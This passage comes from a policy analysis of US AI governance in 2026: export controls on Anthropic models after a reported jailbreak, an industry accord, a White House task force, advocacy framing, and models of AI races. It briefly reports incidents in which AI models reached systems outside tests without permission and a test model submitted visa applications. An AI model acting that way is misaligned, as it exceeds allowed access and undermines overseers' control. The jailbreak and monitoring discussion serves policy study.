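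The security framing therefore determined the order's subject, gave the NSA a central role, and produced a Treasury-led clearinghouse where companies and agencies could coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs. Because of the competition framing, however, the government could not demand anything from AI developers. The White House wrote in a social media post, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models", and said that doing so would chill innovation and free speech. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, welcomed the policy but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled".

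Under the order, nothing "in this section" shall be construed to authorise a compulsory licensing system. This is narrower than the ban on agencies imposing licensing requirements that Defense One reported, because agencies can still use powers they already have under other laws. The Commerce Department did so ten days later.

### Eighteen days without Fable

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the US government, AISI and private testers had together spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable's safeguards before the launch.

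On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its Fable and Mythos models. The order included foreign nationals living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) identified the order as a national security export control from the Commerce Department.

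The government published neither the order nor its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) concludes that the most likely basis was a 2018 law on export controls. This law lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials have often sent such notices about selling chips to particular customers in China, but an order covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented. The administration had ruled out licensing under its new AI order but, if Just Security is right, then imposed a licence requirement under the older law.

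Officials invoked national security to suspend the normal freedom to sell a product, which came close to securitisation in the Copenhagen School's sense. But the theory also requires an audience to accept the security claim, and neither Congress nor the public had seen enough to judge it.

The order was based on a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it also reported that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, agreed that Fable's old and new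 safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

If Anthropic's tests were sound, the order denied foreigners a capability they could get elsewhere. It also hurt American defenders. The NSA, which the June order had just put in charge of identifying dangerous models, was using Mythos 5 and was affected by the controls, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). Danny Jenkins, who runs the cybersecurity company ThreatLocker, said the controls restricted only organisations that "desperately need to test their systems and code".

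Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a supply-chain risk after it refused to loosen limits on military uses of its models. Just Security noted speculation that the government was singling out the company, and said the Commerce Department could end that speculation by publishing guidance on the threat. Without such guidance, nobody outside the government can tell how much officials were reacting to the Amazon report and how much to Anthropic itself. Londoño had warned about this kind of discretion, although he expected the NSA to be the agency using it.

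### The terms of release

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). Nextgov reported that there were around 100. Four days later, he lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable, and Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refused harmless programming requests more often. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter of 30 June also relied on Anthropic's promises to look for security risks and report them, work with the government on releasing current and future models, and disclose malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos. The department reserved the right to require licences again if Anthropic broke these promises or if circumstances changed.

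Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to any model that advanced capabilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power to support their work. The company said some of this built on existing cooperation, but the government now had firmer commitments from one company than it had requested from the whole industry in the June order.

The government also put pressure on other companies without issuing a formal order. In late June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of approved customers at the government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). OpenAI called a short preview the best route to a wider release but said government access reviews should not become the long-term default. It was not legally required to cooperate, but its main rival had just lost two products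 overnight. Axios described the result as "an ad hoc regulatory environment".

Anthropic responded that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for judging "jailbreaks", which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. The scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to tools people already have, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily an attacker can use it, and how easily others can discover it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. Such a scale could stop officials from treating every jailbreak as an emergency, but the companies drafting it stand to lose money when a jailbreak is rated serious.

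### What Britain lost

British users lost both models on 12 June along with everyone else, although AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards. As Anthropic described it, the order made no exception for allies. When Lutnick partly restored access to Mythos 5, he approved only American organisations, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners. AISI had regained at least some access by late July, when it ran the hacking tests in which Mythos 5 attacked outsiders.

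People in Britain who were already uneasy about relying on American technology could now point to the cut-off as a concrete example. Baroness Kidron and Baroness Berger complained of this dependence in 2026. A government that may lose access to foreign models has a reason to want its own, so a measure that Washington justified on security grounds could strengthen the competition frame in an allied country. In July, Marco Rubio told diplomats to push back against talk of a "kill switch", which suggests that Washington saw the problem.

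### "Super Intelligence"

During the summer, attention turned from what hackers might do with a model to what models did during tests. By September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside a test. The June order did not address this, because its vetting process measures how well a model can hack, not how likely it is to hack without permission.

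On 29 September, Trump hosted AI executives at the White House, where six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes one page of text and one of signatures. The text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing" at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

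1. The company monitors each model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensures that the model does not hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

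The first layer covers behaviour close to loss of control, which the June order had left out. The other layers resemble financial auditing at large companies, where auditors inspect managers' work and report to the board. But financial auditors work from legal standards, while the accord leaves the companies to develop standards together at regular meetings. An audit can reveal little if the company has set itself an easy test. The accord also doesn't require a company to delay a model that its auditor considers unsafe.

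Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The accord mentions that turning its measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense, but it creates no new legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", whereas Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Amodei's view is easier to defend, because the companies were promising new checks on behaviour that their existing checks had failed to prevent. The competition framing clearly prevailed. After the most serious run of incidents so far, Trump asked for less than Biden had required in 2023.

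The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official documents and communications (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). He also asked Congress to put the new term into law. The White House fact sheet said he was inaugurating "The Era of Super Intelligence".

The change makes the debate about risk harder to follow. Researchers reserve "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human abilities, which many of them consider the most dangerous kind. Official American usage now applies the term to all AI, including programs that sort tax forms. Less than four weeks before the change, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Whether or not Trump intended it, the new usage makes their bill sound like a proposal to ban every AI system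 in the country.

### An intelligence chief in charge

On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026) lists the other leaders as Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Trump told the task force to keep America in the lead while protecting Americans' interests, so he framed its purpose as competition but put a security official in charge.

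*US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes Clayton's new role as extending well beyond intelligence to leading broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. A director of national intelligence can see classified evidence about foreign attempts to steal or misuse models, and can get the attention of agencies that a civilian testing centre might struggle to reach. But the intelligence agencies work mainly abroad and do much of that work in secret. None of the task force's four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, whose testing centre, CAISI, has worked with AI companies the longest.

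The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. This started a 120-day period, ending around 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the leaders agreed to commission the president's science advisers to study AI risk. The study's three subjects are cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The task force's first case also concerned a model's own conduct, because an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications.

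Michael is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The system resembles Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, but without Congress the task force would struggle to impose the fines or promise the protection from enforcement action that the bill includes.

That week, according to Stan, the leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late reports, inadequate fixes or "a failure to take responsibility". They cannot impose penalties under the accord, but the government has other ways to put pressure on companies. The Commerce Department has kept the option of restoring licences for Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon can end contracts under Trump's June memorandum. Ferguson's commission can act against firms that deceive consumers, which might include a company that falsely advertised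 its compliance with the accord. Companies therefore have reason to cooperate, though they cannot know which failures officials will punish. This uncertainty may encourage caution, but it also gives a company on bad terms with the White House a reason to report as little as it can.

Clayton may also let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). American finance has long had self-regulatory organisations of this kind, but a federal commission supervises them and the law requires most brokers to join. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its October meeting.

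## Did the security framing win access and policy?

By late 2026, American advocates of AI safety could point to a Pentagon committee on advanced AI, several bills with Republican sponsors and a White House task force that had commissioned a study of "model control". Many of them think security language made this possible. There is fairly good evidence that it gave them access to government, but much weaker evidence that it produced rules companies must obey.

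### The advocates' case

The argument for the security framing starts with Republican control of the White House and both chambers of Congress since January 2025. Warnings about enemy hackers or uncontrollable military systems also fall within a defence committee's job, unlike warnings about the far future.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, made the security case to conservatives in Townhall's *Why Conservatives Must Lead on Securing AI* (2025). He invoked President Reagan and "peace through strength", and warned that "bad actors with advanced AI" could build a bioweapon that kills hundreds of millions of people and that enemies could seize power and water systems. He called AI a threat to humanity but did not mention extinction or systems that escape control. He also appealed to distrust of Google and Meta and to fear of surveillance by "the deep state", so his argument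 was partly a warning about the security agencies themselves.

*Making a conservative case for alignment*, an essay from November 2024, draws on conversations with lawmakers. It reports that technological supremacy and national security "consistently resonated with conservatives", and that lawmakers were receptive to a research effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project to make advanced AI follow human intentions.

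The AI Policy Network chose a messenger to suit its audience. Mark Beall, its president of government affairs, is a former Pentagon official who co-wrote a report on frontier AI risks for the State Department, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Legis1 lists the network's lobbying aims as including raising awareness of "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence". Beall therefore used competition with China to raise loss of control openly, as he did at the China committee's hearing in 2025.

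Even critics of the race narrative agree that it works in Washington. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done", Samm Sacks of the think tank New America says in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement in 2023, seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI Action Plan, the centre's advocacy arm, CAIS AF, wrote that the country had a narrow window to "stay ahead in the race".

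The strongest version of the claim is that security arguments reach people who would otherwise not listen, and that many of the remedies are the same whatever the motive. For example, a test for dangerous behaviour works equally well whether its sponsor worries about China or human extinction.

### Four kinds of gain

Success can mean a hearing, a new post or budget, access to models before release, or a binding requirement for developers. Advocates have made some progress on all four, but not always by using security language.

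| Gain | With security language | With other language |
|---|---|---|
| A hearing | The China committee's hearing in June 2025 | House of Lords debates and Canadian hearings, after briefings on extinction |
| A post or budget | The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee; the White House task force | Britain's AI Safety Institute, founded in 2023 |
| Access before release | Up to 30 days under Trump's June 2026 order, if the company agrees | Voluntary tests by the British and American safety institutes |
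| A binding duty on developers | Biden's reporting rules, which Trump revoked; 18 days of export controls on Anthropic | The EU's AI Act; California's frontier AI law |

ControlAI's campaign in Britain is the best counterexample on hearings. García Martínez recalls in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that when the group's staff showed a draft statement to MPs and parliamentary aides, they all replied that "nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it". More than 100 parliamentarians then added their names. In the *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, credits the group's work with a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament.

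ControlAI's campaign was efficient. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, lgonza counts 125 supporters by May 2026, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three full-time staff worked on the campaign. Of the politicians they met who did not already support the cause, nearly half signed afterward. lgonza declares a conflict of interest, as a member of a group that collaborates with ControlAI.

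But the statement combines extinction language with a warning that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", so nobody can tell which part persuaded a given MP. When supporters turned to legislation, they relied more on security. In March 2026, Alex Sobel and other MPs proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The amendment defined an emergency by damage to critical infrastructure, national security or human life.

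Signatures are also a modest kind of access. For the last quarter of 2024 through the last quarter of 2025, lgonza found records of at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with the industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI. The comparison is a little unfair because ControlAI concentrated on ordinary members of Parliament. But ministers decide most policy, and they rejected a ban.

In the United States, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) makes the most specific claim to have helped create a new institution. ARI writes that it "helped shape both House and Senate versions" of section 1535, which created the Pentagon's steering committee. It describes the committee as a way to avoid falling "behind in adopting the new technology". ARI also lobbied for section 1513, which requires a security framework covering the theft of AI systems, tampering and incident reports. It says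 it helped save section 1533, on assessing the Pentagon's AI models, when the two chambers reconciled their bills. An advocacy group has an incentive to claim credit, and ARI does not identify any wording as its own. Still, the claims are plausible, and they show a group with safety concerns successfully influencing a defence bill.

The British and American institutes first got access to unreleased models through voluntary tests, which were described as "safety" work. Security language probably helped that access survive under Trump, and may have extended it. But Anthropic made its firmer promise of early access in June 2026, after the government had cut off two of its products, so coercion is a simpler explanation for that promise than persuasion.

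The advocates have achieved the least on binding duties. Biden's reporting rules and the controls on Anthropic were both short-lived, because a president's officials can undo measures as quickly as they can impose them when they don't need Congress. The duties in the defence act fall mainly on Pentagon officials, though section 1513 could affect companies that want to sell to the Pentagon.

In an open letter, conservative advocates asked Trump to go further and order mandatory safety tests before frontier models are released, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*. Steinhauser and Trump's former strategist Stephen Bannon both signed the letter, but Trump has not issued such an order.

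### What experiments say about the message

If security language causes people to support AI rules, experiments ought to show it. Few have tried, and they point in different directions.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) come closest to a direct comparison in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. In October 2025, they tested 1,063 Americans' reactions to 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, existential risk and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and the least compelling. This forces people to choose, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they can call everything important.

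Messages about jobs scored highest and those about children also did very well, while those about existential risk scored lowest. Messages about weapons got modest scores in between and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. This partly supports Steinhauser, because a security message won support on the right that an extinction message did not, though it was not the strongest message for the public as a whole. The weapons theme covers only misuse, so the result doesn't show how people would respond to messages about China or loss of control.

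The scores are also relative, so a message can finish last and still persuade people. In July 2023, 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In two of the headline experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, which included no security message, warnings of catastrophe raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.25 to 0.28 points on a five-point scale. People may accept that a danger exists without wanting to contact a politician about it.

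Comparing AI risk to a familiar security threat can backfire. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* quotes people who objected to the statement's comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, including one who wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad".

Concrete events may matter more than the choice of frame. In two rounds of dial tests, the research firm Engagious played scripts to separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial up or down as they listened. The July 2026 script cited warnings from the AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. The August script instead told the story of the Hugging Face attack, which most participants had never heard of. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that this script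 had "a sizable persuasive effect".

This is suggestive at best, because Engagious gives neither the number of participants nor their scores, and it changed other parts of the script between the rounds. Its other main finding is evidence against the frame being decisive. In the first round, participants supported six policies, including incident reports and a kill switch, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. Conservatives liked specific measures better than "more regulation" in general.

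Few experiments have tested whether a message about AI risk also makes people want to race. In 2018, the research centre GovAI gave Americans either no article or one of three short articles about an AI arms race with China. The first urged the country to stay ahead, the second quoted Elon Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war, and the third quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for everyone's benefit. The total sample was 2,000, according to GovAI's *Appendix C*.

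Only the second article made a clear difference. Agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI was 27 per cent lower among its readers, according to GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. The nationalist article did not significantly increase support for racing, perhaps because many people already held that view. The Hawking article, which also warned of a catastrophic war, had no clear effect on either question, so the result may depend on small differences in wording or messenger. The survey is also very old for this subject.

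A more recent survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), found that people who saw AI as risky were more supportive of military AI, contrary to the paper's prediction. They may not want rivals to be the only ones with a dangerous technology, or they may simply consider AI important. The finding is a correlation, so it does not show that warning people about AI would make them support an arms race, but it should worry advocates who assume that alarm leads to restraint.

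These studies all concern the public, but the advocates' claim is about officials. The main experiment on officials, reported in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024), took place in late 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank to send one of six emails to each of about 7,300 American state legislators. Some emails told a story about competition or ethics, some gave expert information about one of those topics, and the control emails only introduced the think tank.

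In the experiment, emails to state legislators that told stories about AI increased engagement by 30 per cent compared with control emails, and emails with expert information did about as well. Engagement meant clicking a link, or registering for or attending a webinar. Stories about competition with China did no better in either party than stories about ethical harm, such as a wrongful arrest caused by facial recognition. The experiment therefore does not support the idea that legislators pay attention only when China is mentioned. But state legislators do not run defence policy, and engaging with an email does not show that they would vote for a law.

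Schiff and Schiff did not test messages about extinction or loss of control. No published experiment appears to have compared security and extinction messages on national officials, who are hard to recruit in large numbers. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) notes that there has been relatively little survey research on political elites. Advocates know about this audience mainly from their own meetings, and they don't know how those meetings would have gone with a different message.

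### What else could explain the gains?

The order of events is another way to test whether the security framing worked. Advocates were using security language with Republicans by late 2024, and some results followed in 2025, including Hawley and Blumenthal's bill and the steering committee. But the White House did not consider vetting frontier models until Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, and Congress paid far more attention to shutdown powers after the Hugging Face attack became public that July. Steinhauser himself attributed the change in political mood mostly to more capable AI.

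New capabilities and incidents explain only part of the response. Representatives Moran and Lieu had worked with advocates and drafted their bills before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so Congress had something specific to discuss when the news broke. Security think tanks were also ready to respond. On 7 August, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies published *When It Comes to AI, Why Is 'Out of Control' the Goal?* (Siskind, 2026), an opinion piece calling for stronger federal oversight. The incidents made the issue urgent, and the security framing probably influenced who took it up and what they proposed.

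Politicians on the right could also talk about extinction. According to an account from Rep. Min's office, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked at a panel whether the AI race meant "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Beall, an advocate on the panel, warned instead that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress neglected national security.

Binding duties depended much more on who was president than on the security framing. Both presidents called AI a matter of national security, but Biden imposed reporting rules on that basis and Trump revoked them. Axios reports that AI policy under Trump has "largely been dictated from the White House down". If so, advocates' success depends heavily on a few people around the president, and better language in Congress will have limited effect.

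The effect of money is harder to separate from the effect of framing, because the two are often present together. Four large technology companies employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, according to figures García Martínez quotes. Leading the Future, a political fund that supports the AI industry, planned to spend tens of millions of dollars on the 2026 elections. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reports that an offshoot of the fund would spend millions more on advertisements for federal rules in place of state ones.

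Supporters of AI guardrails also have campaign money. Public First Action announced $15 million to support Republicans who had backed guardrails, starting with advertisements for Senators Hawley, Cotton and Moody and Representative Byron Donalds, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*. This spending cannot explain positions that the four had already taken, but it may encourage their colleagues. One of the group's founders, the former Republican congressman Chris Stewart, also chairs the AI team at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. The institute's *AFPI Launches Artificial Intelligence Team* (2025) lists stronger national security among the team's aims. The security argument, Stewart's standing as a trusted Republican and his group's campaign money could all influence a senator who meets him.

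Public opinion does not explain the timing well. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found broad support for regulating AI across seven countries, and found that political ideology had no effect on that support. American voters told pollsters in 2023 that they were worried about AI, but Congress has still not passed a general law. One reason may be that few people treat AI as a priority. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which about 10,000 people in five countries ranked it below war, climate change and unemployment.

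Both sides can also cite polls. In spring 2025, 72 per cent of 2,000 Americans rated the importance of US leadership in AI at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10, according to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025). But when an April 2026 survey asked voters to choose, most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead (Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats considered it important for the country to be the leader in AI. This gap gives advocates a reason to mention China to Republican politicians, but it does not show that Republican voters would reject an argument that left China out.

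### Duties without the security framing

The European Union and California both imposed binding duties on AI developers without presenting AI mainly as a national security problem. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is a single-market law that exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. These risks include weapons and loss of control, so legislators addressed much the same dangers as the security framing, but in the language of product safety and fundamental rights.

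California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, refers to "catastrophic risk" to the public. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and normally have 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office. The dangers the law covers include a model evading the control of its developer or user. Because these are state rules, they could take effect without any member of Congress believing that the US is in a race with China.

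These cases show that governments can impose a binding duty without the security framing, but not that the framing was useless in Washington, where the politics are different. The EU began work on its law in 2021, has a long tradition of regulating products and has no large AI industry of its own to protect. Democrats dominate California's government. An advocate of the security framing could reasonably reply that nobody has passed a comparable law through a Republican Congress with any framing.

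California's experience also suggests that a bill's requirements can matter more than its language. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 that would have required a kill switch, and a year later he signed one without that requirement. Two AI bills he signed in 2026 also lack it, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. The steering committee, the voluntary tests and the White House accord may likewise have succeeded because they required little of companies.

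Opponents of regulation also use security language. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes Senator Ted Cruz as saying in 2025 that the way to beat China was to innovate faster, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Fortune (2026) reports that Trump has made AI a top priority for national and economic security while trying to restrain state AI laws. In March 2026, his administration argued that a "patchwork" of such laws threatened innovation and national security, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus*. By then, Congress had twice failed to override the states.

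## Does talk of a race make unsafe AI more likely?

In arguing against European-style rules, Senator Cruz treats losing to China as the main danger. Researchers who study AI races often worry more about what competitors will do to avoid losing. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of a real race from the risks of the race narrative. They were concerned that developers would cut corners on safety and that conflict would become more likely, and they looked for ways to describe AI that would encourage collaboration.

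The race narrative is still popular among American political and industry leaders. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and Meta head Mark Zuckerberg's call for actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

### A model of corner-cutting

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set out a simple mathematical model of how competition lowers safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety precautions, *s*, between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

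Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity, or how much it minds the rival winning. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. That would give the follower an expected value of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader succeeds with probability *s*. The follower is indifferent between the two when:

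*s* − Δ = *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* = Δ/*e*

If the leader takes more precautions than this, the follower gains by taking fewer and overtaking the leader. The leader therefore settles at a safety level of Δ/*e*, capped at 1, which is complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result without the algebra. The probability of disaster is 1 minus the leader's safety level.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety level | Risk of disaster |
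|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |

In the second row, for example, the follower would have to cut its safety to 0.3 to win, and winning that way is worth 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.3 (0.5 × 0.6).

This formula gives some support to both sides of the argument about race talk. Hostile rhetoric may raise enmity (*e*), which makes a disaster more likely, while guarding model weights and restricting a rival's access to chips may widen the lead (Δ), which makes it less likely. The risk depends only on the ratio of the two, so if enmity rises by a quarter, the lead must also grow by a quarter to keep the risk the same. An advocate whose warnings about China persuade Congress to protect model weights could therefore raise the risk by increasing enmity and lower it by widening the lead. But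 if the lead is larger than the enmity, the leader can choose complete safety, and somewhat more hostility does no harm.

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but their derivation uses only the follower's enmity. If the United States is ahead, its level of safety depends on how much China would mind an American victory, not on how much Americans fear a Chinese one. In their model, the most dangerous rhetoric is therefore talk of what America would do with its victory. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, cite an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a coalition of democracies to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991". Leaders in Beijing and Moscow have good reason to dislike that comparison, because 1991 was the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

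In the model, more competitors and more information can also raise the risk. Armstrong and colleagues' formula averages the risk over teams with random capabilities. If capabilities range evenly from 0 to 0.5 and enmity is 1, the average is 83 per cent for two teams and 92 per cent for five. The risk is higher with five because the leader's margin over the runner-up tends to shrink as more teams join. If the two teams knew nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, the risk would be 75 per cent. A government that measures exactly how far ahead it is, as the Commerce Department asked CAISI to do in 2025, could in theory make corner-cutting more tempting.

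But ignorance also has risks. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can hinder trust, and Rendall and colleagues warn that states unsure of the balance of power may go to war because each expects to win. In "Racing Toward Clarity", a paper in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI development could make relations between great powers more stable.

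### What the model leaves out

Nobody can measure enmity or a lead on these scales, so the percentages show only the direction of each factor's effect. The model assumes that the race happens once, with fixed capabilities, and that the teams cannot negotiate, steal from each other or change course after an accident. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out another assumption, that a disaster harms all the competitors equally.

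The model also assumes that precautions always slow development, which Jack Clark of Anthropic disputed at the China committee's hearing. If some precautions also make a product better, companies will take them even in a close race, and the formula applies only to the other precautions.

The model's most serious limitation here is that everybody in it is already racing. It can show how hostility makes a race more dangerous, but not whether talk can start one between countries that would otherwise hold back.

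A recent experiment supports part of the mechanism. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired 338 people and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more right away. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or drawing, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

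Fernández Domingos and Han found no support for either of their preregistered hypotheses. People did not play significantly more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis, however, players were more likely to make unsafe choices after their rival had done so. For a player who was level with the rival and had just played safe, the odds of making an unsafe choice next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just made one. Players who were behind also took more risks than those ahead, although the statistical evidence for this was weaker.

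These results fit the idea that people copy a rival's risk-taking and fear falling behind. But the players faced only private losses, whereas a serious AI disaster could also harm people who had taken every precaution. Fernández Domingos and Han described the race the same way to every player, so the experiment cannot show what effect talk of a race has.

### Can belief in a race start one?

Katzke and Futerman start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, above all that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. They argue that if this is true, racing is extremely dangerous. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. An AI that could defeat the world's armies would also be the worst kind of system to lose control of. For the advantage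 to be decisive, the AI's abilities would probably have to improve so fast that researchers had little time to learn how to control it. Even if they did learn, the few people in charge of the AI could use it to overthrow their own government.

They conclude from this that the two countries face a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so its beliefs about its rival don't matter. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race.

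In a trust dilemma, talk could lead a country to race by making it trust its rival less. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each country gets 10 if both hold back, 6 if it races alone, 3 if both race, and 0 if it alone holds back. A government that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p* can expect 10*p* from restraint and 6*p* + 3(1 − *p*) from racing, so restraint is better if *p* is above 3/7, or about 43 per cent. If belligerent speeches lower the government's estimate of *p* from 50 to 40 per cent, it will start racing, even though the technology and both countries' interests are unchanged.

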